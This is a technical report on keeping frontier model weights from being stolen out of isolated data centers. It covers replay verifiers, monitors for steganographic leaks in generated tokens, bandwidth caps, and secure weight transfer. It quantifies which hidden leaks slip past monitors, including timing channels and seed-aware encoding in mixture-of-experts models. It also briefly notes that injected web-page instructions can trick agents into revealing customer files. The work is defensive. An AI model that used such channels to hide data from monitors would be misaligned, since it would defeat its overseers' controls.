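Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With only three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers for each token, in an order that can depend on how many other requests it is processing. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs.

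*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model, with random sampling switched off, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt 1,000 times to OpenAI's 4o-mini with a fixed seed, and the text split into two versions at about 5% of the points in the resulting tree of answers. When they ran a small Llama model on their own hardware, the figure was only 0.2%.

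Karvonen and colleagues developed a score called Token-DiFR to separate noise from tampering. In the kind of sampling they studied, the software gives each token a total, *z* = *l* + *Tg*, and picks the token with the highest total. Here *l* is the model's raw score for the token, *T* is the temperature (a setting for how random the output is) and *g* is a random number fixed by the seed. The Token-DiFR score is the gap between the verifier's winning total and the total of the token the server sent. A gap of 0.01 could easily be noise, but a gap of 4 would be very hard to explain as noise.

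In tests on three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where a token didn't match, there were usually only two or three possible alternatives. The score could show within 300 tokens that a server was running a cheaper 4-bit copy of a model.

In one of their simulated faults, which resembles a slow leak, the software ignored the model's probabilities 1% of the time and picked at random between the two leading tokens. A thief who controlled those picks could send about 0.01 bits per token. When the honest servers used different types of GPU, the standard score did not detect this fault in the 30-billion-parameter model, but a version that gave more weight to rare large gaps did. An owner who wants to detect small leaks should therefore run the verifier on the same hardware and software as the server.

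Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by letting a smaller one propose tokens for it to approve. Some versions accept any proposal that is likely enough, which would give a thief more tokens to choose from.

### A bound on what gets past the verifier

The noise gives a thief somewhere to hide. Rinberg and colleagues therefore ask how much information the verifier would still let through, whatever method the thief uses. They estimate how likely an honest server would be to produce each token under the logged seed, then sort the tokens into three classes:

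| Class | Rule | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Noise could plausibly explain the token | log₂ of the number of safe tokens at that position |
| Suspicious | Noise is an unlikely explanation, but the token is among the model's top choices | 3 bits, with a cut-off at the top 8 |
| Dangerous | Noise is an unlikely explanation, and the token is not among the top choices | About 16 bits, the whole vocabulary |

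In most positions only one token is safe, so the thief can send log₂ 1 = 0 bits there. The middle class of tokens exists because the likelihood estimate is imperfect. For one model, the estimate gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the highest possible suspicion score.

The tests covered four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier cut the information a thief could send out to less than 0.5% of the maximum, slowing theft at least 200-fold. The estimated time to steal a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day rose from one day to more than 200.

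The 200-fold figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit because it compares the verifier with having no inspection at all, when a thief could use all 16 bits of every token and send gibberish. A thief who already has to write plausible text can send only about 1 bit per token. The verifier would cut that to 0.08 bits (0.5% of 16), a slowdown of about 12-fold. But 0.08 bits per token is an upper limit, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much slower.

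They also derive a tighter limit for a receiver who doesn't know the seed. If 2% of positions offer two acceptable tokens and the rest offer only one, a leak can carry little more than 0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token. The proof also assumes that the compromised server has no time to search many possible answers for a favourable one. They warn that a thief might find prompts where more than 2% of positions offer two acceptable tokens.

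All these limits depend on parts of the system that the thief must not control: the log must be complete, the choice of answers to check must be unpredictable, and the seeds must come from a trusted source. A thief who could pick seeds could keep trying new ones until an honest-looking answer carried the right message. The verifier holds the weights, so in the draft SL5 design it would have to be inside the Weight Enclave. It needs to send out only a verdict on each answer, which allows a very tight cap on its outbound traffic. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running several verifiers under separate teams. They present the method mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4 that could later contribute to SL5.

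### Catching a patient leak

At 1 million tokens per second, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-alarm rate as 1 in 100 tokens in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another. A verifier that checked every token would wrongly flag 10,000 tokens per second at the first rate and 100 at the second. The researchers leave it to each company to decide how to combine these warnings.

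Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose detecting hidden weights by looking at where a server's answers differ from a replay. Honest servers disagree with the replay 10–40% of the time when the two leading tokens are nearly tied, but less than 0.1% of the time when one token leads clearly. Counting answers with a mismatch would not help, since between 41% and 87% of honest answers in their tests contained at least one.

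Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. A simplified version with a single test shows how it works. Suppose 20% of honest answers contain a mismatch where one token had a clear lead. The monitor triples its score after each such answer and halves it after any other. Honest traffic then leaves the score unchanged on average, since

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1

On honest traffic, a score of this kind has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. If a leak raised the share of such answers to 60%, the score would typically pass 200 after about 14 answers. The real monitor averages seven tests with different thresholds and adjusts its multipliers as it runs. Its total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, allowing for errors in estimating the honest rates.

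The results depend heavily on whether the thief can see the seed. A thief who can see it deviates only at near-ties, while one who cannot see it deviates in places where noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

| Model | Leak without the seed, bits per token | Median answers until alarm | Fastest leak tested with the seed, bits per token | Share caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
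| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

In these tests, the monitor caught every leak by a thief who lacked the seed and never raised a false alarm. It therefore looks well worth keeping the seed away from software that might be compromised, for example by choosing tokens on a separate machine.

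The two models with poor results are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. They had three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two, which made stolen data easier to hide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that rounding differences may change which parts a token passes through, but four models are too few to confirm this.

They also tried the three-class rule with an alarm triggered by the first dangerous token. It missed every leak by a thief without the seed and flagged all the honest traffic. Rinberg and colleagues never proposed this policy, so the result shows only that single tokens are a poor basis for an alarm.

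The tests were easier than real service in at least one way, because the server handled one request at a time, and varying numbers of simultaneous requests are a major source of noise. The test prompts also came from the same collection as those used to set the thresholds. If customers changed their habits, the owner would have to remeasure the honest rates, or the 1% guarantee might no longer hold. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of all three papers on replay, so they do not confirm each other independently.

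### Leak rates as theft times

The following table shows how long theft would take at these rates for a service that produces 1 million tokens per second, or about 350 gigabytes of text a day. The last two columns are for compressed copies of the weights, including one at the 1.15 bits per weight that Brown and colleagues reached on a small model.

| Leak, bits per token | Situation | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits | 1.15 bits |
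|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No inspection | 5.8 days | 2.9 days | 20 hours |
| 1 | Text only has to look plausible (est.) | 93 days | 46 days | 13 days |
| 0.08 | Upper limit with replay | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 5.5 months |
| 0.03 | Leak missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.5 years | 4.2 years | 1.2 years |

A monitor that misses a leak of 0.03 bits per token over 250 answers might still detect it over 8.5 years. At this rate of output, the service would write 250 answers of average length in less than a tenth of a second. However, the monitor can detect a leak only if the leak raises the rate of unusual mismatches above the calibrated limit, so a leak that stays below that limit could continue indefinitely.

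A research enclave sends out much less model text. The sampled transcripts estimated earlier total about 600 million tokens a day, and at 0.03 bits per token, the example model would take about 1,200 years to leak through them. Commands from agents working outside the enclave could leak the weights faster. At the estimated 20 Mbps, this would take under five days without inspection, or about 13 years if inspection limited the leak to 0.03 bits per token. The owner would still have to raise the outbound cap to 20 Mbps to let the commands through, so if the verifier failed, the weights could leak in under five days.

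Small secrets can leak in every case. The undetected leak on Qwen3-30B-A3B would have carried about 2,100 bits in 250 answers, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys.

### Removing the noise

If a server and its verifier computed exactly the same numbers, every mismatch would be evidence of a fault or theft, and a thief could not hide data in the choice of tokens. Engineers already want identical results for other reasons, such as debugging. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese company's models, describes software that helps with debugging by giving bit-for-bit identical results in training and inference.

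Reports differ widely on how much exact reproducibility slows a model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) says that the first public software for this purpose, from Thinking Machines Lab, added about 62% overhead, and that engineers working on SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced that to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 56% fall in throughput when a single request in a group needed exact results, because the whole group had to use the slower software. DeepSeek describes its own overhead as minimal, and *Detent* (2026) reports near-normal speed on servers with several GPUs. An enclave's owner might accept even the larger slowdowns, since research transcripts are a small part of what a cluster computes.

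Existing products may not be exact enough yet. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the reproducible modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program, in four configurations. With a Llama model, three of the four passed every comparison. With a Gemma model, all four failed in every category. Some of the worst failures came from comparing text generated token by token with the same text processed in one pass, which is the comparison a verifier relies on. One configuration matched in only 3 of 384 cases. The differences are tiny, though, and often leave the chosen token unchanged.

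Their own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and computer-checked proofs support its design. It is slower than the normal modes of the other two programs. They tested honest servers, so the result does not show how well Vosti works against theft.

Another approach is to reproduce the conditions of the original run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that certain groups of batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) give identical results. A verifier that knew the original batch size could use any batch size from the same group.

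### Metrics, logs and charts

Replay works because the verifier knows everything that went into an answer. Similarly, the fewer values a research file could honestly contain, given what the checker already knows, the less a thief can hide in it. The replay experiments covered only model-written text, so the figures below are calculated rather than measured. They give the most a thief could hide by controlling every permitted value.

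| Output | Size as sent | Measure | Most a thief could hide afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged metrics, one day | 288 MB | A fixed schema with 20,001 permitted values per record | 2.6 MB |
| One million log lines | 200 MB | Message numbers from a list of 1,000 | 1.2 MB |
| One chart | 3 MB | 200 three-digit points, drawn as a chart outside | 250 bytes |
| Sampled transcripts, one day | 2.4 GB | Replay, at 0.03 bits per token | 2.3 MB |

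The first row uses the loss schema described earlier, so each loss can carry at most 14.3 bits. The trusted software at the boundary has to fill in the time, run number and field names, or the thief could hide data in those too. With both the metrics and the transcripts treated this way, a thief could hide about 5 megabytes a day. The example model would take more than 500 years to leak, compared with about a year if the thief could use the full 2.7 gigabytes a day.

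Rounding a number removes about 3.3 bits of space for hidden data per decimal digit dropped. But a thief can hide data in the new last digit just as well as in the old one, and a false last digit may matter so little that researchers never notice it.

Averaging inside the enclave protects against a thief who controls only a few machines. If 2,500 servers each report a number between 0 and 100, one server can move the average by at most 0.04. If the average is rounded to a whole number before release, a shift of that size changes the published figure only about 4% of the time. A thief who controls the averaging program can publish any number, so the owner should run two independently written programs on separate machines and release a result only when the two agree.

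A second program can recompute some results from stored data, such as evaluation scores from transcripts or averages from raw readings. With fully reproducible training software, a verifier could also repeat a random 1% of training steps and compare the loss, for about 1% more computing. Temperatures and processing times vary from run to run, so a repeat would never match exactly. Rounding and averaging are the main options for these measurements.

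If transcripts also contain output from tools the model used, the verifier would have to rerun those tools as well as replay the model's own words, because a thief could forge the tool output. The choice of transcripts can also carry a message. Picking 1,200 of 120,000 each day can convey about 9,700 bits, enough for 37 encryption keys. A random draw made outside the enclave and sent in through the inward path would remove that choice.

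### Activations, code and written reports

*Your Model Is Leaking* (2026) tests whether a compromised program can hide information in activations that an organisation records and shares with people who have different access rights. In eleven models from seven families, most of the hidden information was still recoverable from the recorded files, and the defences tested did not reliably detect or remove it. The thief must be able to alter activations while the model runs and read the saved files later. The result is another reason to keep activations inside the enclave.

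Replay works on code written by a model, which consists of tokens like any other answer, but not on code written by a person, which has no seed to replay. Cleaning up source code at the guard and renaming variables removes many of the choices that do not affect what the program does, but many others remain, such as the order of independent steps.

Reports by human authors can't be replayed either. The author could approve the final text on a separate device that signs it, and the guard could reject anything changed afterwards. This would stop malware from altering the report, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest author from hiding data in it. A trusted model could also reword the report before release, which should destroy messages hidden in word choice, but the author would have to check that the meaning hadn't changed.

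A human reviewer can ask why a chart needs 10 megabytes or why a report includes a table that nobody requested. But the reviewer has almost no chance of finding well-hidden data, since even software that examines every byte cannot distinguish it from text with nothing hidden in it without replaying the computation.

For written reports, the small volume protects the weights better than inspection does. A hundred ten-page reports a day come to about 3 megabytes of plain text. Even if every byte carried stolen weights, sending out the example model would take about 900 years. But an encryption key would fit in a single sentence, so the owner has to keep keys where compromised software cannot read them. Rinberg and colleagues recommend protecting the keys for checkpoints and backups in dedicated hardware.

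## Can users be served from weights held in an isolated domain?

Stealing the example model's weights through a hundred written reports a day would take centuries, but a popular chatbot sends out a day's worth of those reports in less than a second. Today's diodes and guards are fast enough for such a service, but a connection that can carry answers to millions of users can also carry the weights. A developer could serve a thousand or so people from an isolated cluster with a tight cap on outbound data. For a large public service, the cap alone would delay a thief by only a few days, so the developer would also have to inspect the answers and respond quickly to alarms.

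### One request, from the user to the model and back

Thiergart and colleagues provide no route for public users in the draft SL5 Standard. A Weight Enclave does accept requests through an API, an interface that programs use to query the model, but only from inside the SL5 Network. A developer who wanted to serve outsiders would have to add a route, perhaps like this:

1. The user's browser connects to a front end, a group of ordinary servers on the low side. The front end checks the account, applies usage limits and gives the request a number.
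2. The front end writes the prompt and a few settings into a record with a fixed format and signs it.
3. An inward diode carries the record across the boundary.
4. A guard on the high side checks the signature, format and length, and stores a copy of the prompt.
5. A scheduler in the enclave groups the request with others, and the model writes an answer. The random seed comes from a machine that the inference servers cannot control.
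6. The inference server removes the model's intermediate reasoning and passes on the answer.
7. An outward guard matches the answer to a stored prompt, checks its length and keeps a copy for later replay. The guard fills in the request number itself, which leaves the server fewer places to hide data.
8. The answer passes through a rate limiter and an outward diode, and the front end delivers it to the user.

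The answer also serves as an acknowledgement. If the diode loses a prompt, no answer arrives, and the front end can send the prompt again after a few seconds.

This route has the same weakness as any pair of opposed diodes, because malware in the enclave can receive instructions and send data back. If the service is public, anyone with an account can send a prompt containing a code phrase that the malware recognises, then read stolen weights in the reply, without breaking into the low side.

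### From tokens per second to theft times

A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, or 32 bits. A service that sends out 1 million tokens per second therefore needs

1,000,000 × 32 = 32,000,000 bits per second

or 32 Mbps. If each answer appears at 50 tokens per second, this is enough for 20,000 answers at once. OPSWAT's basic 100 Mbps diode could carry it. A thief who filled the same channel with weights would have the example model in 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days, and a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight in half that time.

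Large providers handle far more text. Traffic through Google's APIs reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, or about 533 million a second (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* describes these as tokens that the models "process", so the figure probably includes prompts as well as answers. The table shows how much would leave the domain if answers made up a tenth of the tokens or, at the extreme, all of them. The services in the first three rows are invented.

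| Service | Tokens sent out per second | Rate | Time to send the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 analysts, 20,000 tokens each per day | 230 | 7.4 kbps | 34 years |
| 5,000 employees, 1 million tokens each per day | 58,000 | 1.9 Mbps | 50 days |
| Large text service | 1 million | 32 Mbps | 2.9 days |
| Google's APIs, if a tenth of tokens are answers | 53 million | 1.7 Gbps | 78 minutes |
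| Google's APIs, if all tokens are answers | 533 million | 17 Gbps | 8 minutes |

Several models and many data centers presumably share Google's traffic, so a single enclave would send less than this. But spreading a service over several sites that hold the same model doesn't protect the weights, because an attacker can combine what leaks from each site.

Bandwidth is not the obstacle even at Google's scale. If nine tenths of the tokens are prompts, the prompts need about 15 Gbps inward, which four guards at 4 Gbps each could inspect and a single 100 Gbps diode could carry. The outward rate tends to grow, so a cap set just above normal traffic would have to rise with it. Rijo reports that Google's API traffic rose 40% in three months, a pace that would nearly quadruple it in a year.

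Compressing the answers would help somewhat. At the 18% that Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues achieved with an ordinary open model, the large text service would need 5.8 Mbps, and stealing the weights would take 16 days.

The cap also determines how quickly the developer must react to an alarm. At 32 Mbps, a thief who sends weights openly gets 1% of the example model in 42 minutes. At 1.7 Gbps, the same amount takes 47 seconds, so the outward path would have to close automatically.

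A given detector provides less protection against hidden leaks as a model becomes more popular, because the service sends out more tokens. At 0.08 bits per token, the upper limit with replay, the example model would take 3.2 years to leak from the large text service, but only about 22 days from a service that sends out 53 million tokens per second.

All these times assume that the thief can read every answer. A thief who controls the front end could, unless the outward guard encrypted each answer for the user who asked for it. With that encryption, the thief would need customer accounts. If the thief had 200,000 accounts, the number Brown and colleagues assumed, each limited to 10,000 tokens a day, the theft would take 125 days if the answers could be raw data. It would take about 11 years if they had to pass for ordinary text carrying 1 hidden bit per token. Per-account limits and checks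 on who opens accounts may therefore protect the weights more than a general cap does.

### Images and speech

A 1-megabyte image takes up as much space as 250,000 tokens. AdExchanger reports that Google's models generated more than 1.5 billion assets for advertisers in the third quarter of 2026. Some of those may have been text, but if each had been a 1-megabyte image, sending them all out would have required an average of 1.5 Gbps. A channel of that size could carry the example model out of the domain in less than an hour and a half.

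A developer could avoid most of this traffic by putting the image generator outside the enclave. The protected model would write a description of the picture, and a less valuable model on the low side would draw it. A description of 200 tokens is 800 bytes, over a thousand times smaller than the image. The picture might be worse than one drawn by the protected model, particularly when the user asks for precise changes to an existing image.

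Sending speech as text allows a similar saving. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 200 tokens, or 800 bytes, a minute. The same minute of audio takes up 180 kilobytes at 24 kbps, a typical rate for compressed speech. Sending 10,000 simultaneous conversations out as audio would take 240 Mbps, enough to leak the example model in 9 hours. Sending them as text and generating the voice outside the isolated domain would take about 1 Mbps, and leaking the model at that rate would take 87 days. The text could include marks for tone and pauses, but a model that produces speech directly would lose some of its expressiveness.

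Incoming files put more strain on the guards than on the cap. One in five searches in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, involves voice, images or documents, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. If each of those searches included a 500-kilobyte file and the rest contained only a few hundred bytes of text, files would make up more than 99% of incoming traffic.

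The Free Press Journal also reports more than 50 billion visual searches a month, or about 19,000 per second. At 500 kilobytes per image, they would need 77 Gbps, or about 20 guards at 4 Gbps each. Google is unlikely to send all of them to its best model. A guard should decode and rebuild every image before it enters the enclave, since anyone could send a malicious one.

### Agents that call outside tools

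Many services now use tools and outside data as well as answering questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists retrieved documents and MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, among the sources of a model's input and output. An agent using these tools may run for a hundred turns, and on each one it sends a command across the boundary and gets a result back.

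Suppose 100,000 agents run at once and each sends a 2-kilobyte command every ten seconds. The commands use 160 Mbps of outbound bandwidth, enough to leak the example model in 14 hours. Results of 20 kilobytes each add 1.6 Gbps of inbound traffic.

Agents also give a thief an easier way to collect the data. A chatbot's answer goes to the person who asked, but an agent's command might fetch a web page from any address the agent chooses. Malware could put stolen data in that address and send the request to the thief's server. Web pages also bring outsiders' text into the enclave, which may include instructions that trick the agent into revealing a customer's files. Diodes can't prevent either problem because both use permitted traffic.

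Software on the low side could restrict each agent to certain services and require every command to follow a fixed format. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security tasks, which suggests that they did not consider existing permission systems sufficient. One contributor co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, though RAND had independent reviewers check the work for such bias.

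Moving tools inside the enclave removes the outward traffic. This works for copies of manuals or past reports, but not for live prices or a customer's email.

Alternatively, the protected model could plan the work and a weaker model outside could issue the commands, as the draft SL5 Standard suggests for research experiments. If the plan for a hundred-turn task fits in 2 kilobytes, it replaces 200 kilobytes of commands. The 100,000 agents would then need 1.6 Mbps, and stealing the weights at that rate would take 58 days. But the weaker model would have to handle unexpected results on its own or get a new plan, and customers might notice the difference in quality.

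### RAND's secure inference data center

The secure inference data centers that RAND proposed in August 2026 could serve a limited group of users. RAND wants the facilities to protect the secrecy and integrity of the weights, the algorithms and the users' data.

Partitioning divides the facility's computers into parts that can communicate only through a few defined connections, so an intruder in one part does not automatically reach the others. Data diodes make some flows physically one-way. Where parts exchange messages, RAND calls for formally verified "cross-realm" protocols.

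A proof about such a protocol could show, for example, that only answers to logged requests leave the part holding the weights, and that each answer is within a fixed length. It could not rule out data hidden in an answer's wording, because that depends on how the model chose the words. Replay or a low cap would still be needed to address that risk.

Proofs are practical only for small systems, so RAND proposes a "concept-to-circuit" method that develops the system from the initial idea down to the hardware and includes only the features the facility needs. An ordinary server runs an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code, most of which an inference facility would never use.

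The software also stays fixed. A facility that only runs a trained model could keep the same programs for months, whereas a research cluster receives new code many times a day, which would invalidate proofs almost as fast as engineers could write them. Fixed software also makes replay easier, because the server and the verifier can run identical versions. But engineers could not quickly repair a fault, install faster software or adapt the facility to a model with a new structure.

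RAND recommends these facilities for uses such as national security and emergency response, but not for general service, and the traffic arithmetic supports this. A thousand analysts reading text need an average of only 7.4 kbps in total. Even with a cap ten times higher to allow for busy hours, copying out the example model's weights would take more than three years. A consumer chatbot with images, web searches and frequent new features needs nearly everything that RAND's design leaves out.

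### Delay, batches and stored context

The boundary devices don't have to slow a conversation much. Everfox claims that its guard adds about a millisecond, which is far less than the tenth of a second a signal takes to travel 10,000 kilometres and back. Inspection can add far more delay if it holds back text that a chatbot would normally display while writing it.

At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to write. If the guard waits for the whole answer before checking it, the user sees nothing for those ten seconds. If it checks and releases the answer in blocks of 50 tokens, the first words appear after about a second, but the guard can't take back earlier blocks if a later one looks suspicious.

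The timing of the blocks can also leak information. If malware could choose between early and late release for each block, it could leak up to 20 kbps across 20,000 simultaneous answers. At that rate, leaking the example model would take almost 13 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take about 13 milliseconds. The guard can prevent this by storing blocks and releasing them on a fixed schedule.

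Isolation can also increase the number of processors needed. To write the next token, a model that uses all its weights must read the full terabyte from memory. A group of processors with a combined memory speed of 50 terabytes per second can do this 50 times a second, and each read can serve a whole batch of requests. With 100 requests per batch, one group writes 5,000 tokens per second, so serving 1 million tokens per second takes 200 groups. If the developer put customers in separate partitions and the batches shrank to 25 requests, it would need 800 groups. A single enclave for all customers avoids the need for these extra processors but doesn't isolate customers from one another.

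Providers also save computing through prompt caching, which keeps the model's intermediate results for text that several requests share, such as a long contract that a user asks about repeatedly. These results are much larger than the text. If they took up 100 kilobytes per token, the results for a 100,000-token contract would fill 10 gigabytes and take 42 minutes to send out at 32 Mbps. The cache therefore has to stay inside the enclave, where it can save just as much computing, provided the enclave has enough storage and keeps different customers' data apart.

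Keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave reduces outward traffic with few drawbacks. If a model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning for every 500-token answer, only a ninth of its text has to leave. A service that generates 1 million tokens per second could then run on a 3.6 Mbps outbound link, and stealing the weights would take 26 days instead of 2.9. Users could not follow the reasoning, and the enclave would have to store it for agents that need it at the next turn.

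The verifier still has to process the hidden reasoning, because the answer depends on it. Replaying everything would take roughly 40 to 67 groups of processors on top of the 200, while replaying 1% would take less than one group. Almost any service could therefore spare the processors to replay a small sample, but a leak could continue for longer before the verifier found enough suspicious answers to raise an alarm.

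### Inspecting conversations that users want to keep private

A guard that reads every answer protects the developer's weights but reduces the user's privacy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that users want something close to an end-to-end encrypted channel that only the user and the model can read. Users also benefit when they can check that the service doesn't save, copy or log their data. Replay, however, requires the developer to keep every prompt and answer for at least a short time. A service that sends out 1 million answer tokens per second, with nine prompt tokens for each, would log about 3.5 terabytes a day.

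Trusted execution environments could reduce the conflict. Such an environment is a protected area of a processor whose memory even the operating system cannot read, and it can produce a signed statement of which program it is running. The user's device could encrypt a prompt so that only a guard running in this protected area could decrypt it. The front end couldn't read the prompts it carried, so screening for harmful requests would have to move into the protected area. An outside auditor could examine the guard's program and confirm that it deletes its logs after a day.

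This requires a change to how the draft SL5 Standard encrypts data. Thiergart and colleagues want data to stay encrypted until it reaches the AI processor and to be encrypted again before it leaves. If that applied to the answers sent to users, the outward guard could not inspect them unless it also had a key.

Current hardware also has weaknesses. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell processors depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and that vendors do not claim their commercial designs resist physical attacks. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, would remove the need for a protected area, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered it too immature for AI inference at the required scale and speed.

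Another approach is to record fingerprints of the data that crosses the boundary, rather than the text itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes network taps that compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving a cluster. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. The operator sends that data to a checking facility designed to preserve privacy, and cannot substitute other data because the hash would no longer match. The gateway also removes signals hidden in timing and network headers. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

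MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines such fixed records with random sampling, so the operator cannot know in advance which computations the auditor will repeat. It also proposes repeating those computations on several different trusted machines and wiping memory.

Both proposals concern checks between parties that distrust each other, such as states bound by an AI agreement. In a commercial service, the proposals could keep employees from browsing conversations, but the operator would still have to store the text until the deadline for a challenge had passed.

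### Models already running on classified networks

AI models already run on isolated government networks. Unlike in the public service described above, the users work on the same protected network as the model, so prompts and answers don't have to cross its boundary.

Kobuke, of Google Public Sector, describes how the US Air Force worked with Google and the contractor General Dynamics Information Technology to deploy an air-gapped version of Google's cloud in a rugged, transportable unit. The unit can handle work classified up to Secret and suits small teams whose connections are poor or under attack. The isolation protects the military's data and lets the team keep working when the network fails.

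Arguments for such systems also usually start with the customer's data. In *Securing Intelligence*, a report in MIT's online archive, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped AI, citing concerns about security, privacy and data sovereignty, meaning control over where data are held and whose laws apply to them. For the developer of a frontier model, a copy at a customer's site is another place from which someone could steal the weights. A transportable unit is especially exposed because a thief might take the whole machine.

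Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) describe a smaller design with the same problem in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*. Their terminal, intended for settings such as hospitals and banks, runs its own model and has no network connection. Signed data arrive by one-way broadcast or through a diode, and output leaves only by an optical channel. Srinivasan and Vasu argue that a network attacker cannot reach the terminal, assuming that nobody tampered with the hardware during manufacture. Srinivasan's company has filed a provisional patent application for parts of the design.

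The argument does not cover an attacker in the room. If malware made the screen show ten large QR codes a second, each holding 3 kilobytes, a nearby camera could copy a 10-gigabyte model in about four days. The design may well protect patients' records from a remote attacker, but it puts a copy of the weights in every terminal.

Developers want to place a model on a customer's machines without letting the customer copy it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this as a separate aim from protecting users' data and say it needs a separate design. The security company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth in importance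 and described it as something engineers still have to design and build.

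## How can trained weights reach the data centers that deploy them?

A developer who serves a model from an isolated domain first has to move the weights there. If the model was trained on a cluster elsewhere, this transfer is the only flow out of that cluster that consists of the weights themselves. Under a cap of 100 kbps, transferring the example model would take two and a half years. Raising the cap to 2.2 Gbps would cut this to an hour, but a thief could then steal the weights just as quickly. Inspection can't protect this transfer, because the guard would have to release the data it is meant to block. The developer has to rely on encryption and on tight control of the people and equipment that handle the transfer.

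### Courier, cable or one building

| Method | Delivery time for the example model | What a thief would need | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted disks, with two people guarding them | About a day | A disk and its key | Too slow for frequent updates |
| Encrypted link at 100 Gbps | 80 seconds | A recording of the traffic and a way to decrypt it, or control of one end | Gives the enclave a fast exit |
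| Training and serving in one building | None | A way out of that building's enclave | The building's size and power supply limit both activities |

If training and deployment share one building, the weights don't have to be shipped. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a setup close to this, in which training and inference GPUs share a fast network and the same inference software handles customers, evaluations and reinforcement learning. Users far away would hardly notice the delay. But a large developer may not find enough electricity in one place, and a fire or power failure would stop both training and service. A backup copy elsewhere would still have to be shipped.

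Training and serving systems that share a building also share an outward path. An enclave that only trains models can manage with a very low cap on outbound data, but one that serves the public needs a much higher cap. Separate sites let the developer keep the low cap for unreleased models. They protect a released model less, because a thief can attack the serving site instead.

### The draft SL5 Standard's rules for moving weights

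Each Weight Enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to the others, so Thiergart and colleagues require anything above the outbound cap to travel on encrypted media with "appropriate physical safeguards", which the draft doesn't define. Smaller files can apparently use the ordinary outward path. For example, a 100-megabyte adapter could leave one enclave in 2.2 hours at 100 kbps, cross the SL5 Network and enter another enclave by its inward path.

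The rule about two encryptors from different suppliers applies to the SL5 Network's links between sites, such as a research office and a data center. The encryptors are inline, meaning they encrypt everything passing through a cable, and each needs validation to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. Government contractors can also obtain devices that the NSA certifies to a higher standard. The draft leaves open whether developers need these devices and how to provide spares for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail.

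Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether long links can withstand attacks by the most capable states "even with multiple validated inline encryptors in series". They invite evidence either way and say it may change the requirements.

The draft doesn't describe the attack behind this doubt, but several are plausible. A state could secretly tap a fibre, record the traffic for years and wait for a way to decrypt it. An insider who configures both encryptors could weaken them. An intruder at the receiving end would not need to break the encryption, because the equipment there decrypts the traffic.

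Encrypting the weights before they enter the link would help, because a thief who defeated both encryptors would still have only an encrypted file. However, malware inside the enclave could send an unencrypted copy through the same link, protected only by the two encryptors. Shipping the weights on disks reduces this risk because the enclave has no fast outbound connection between shipments.

### A petabyte a day is 93 gigabits per second

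A vehicle full of disks can match a fast network link. A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits and a day has 86,400 seconds, so delivering a petabyte in a day gives an average rate of

8 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 86,400 ≈ 93 Gbps

The same trip carrying only the example model averages 93 Mbps. A link at that speed would start delivering the file almost immediately, whereas the courier delivers nothing until the end of the day. A day's delay should rarely matter for a model that took months to train.

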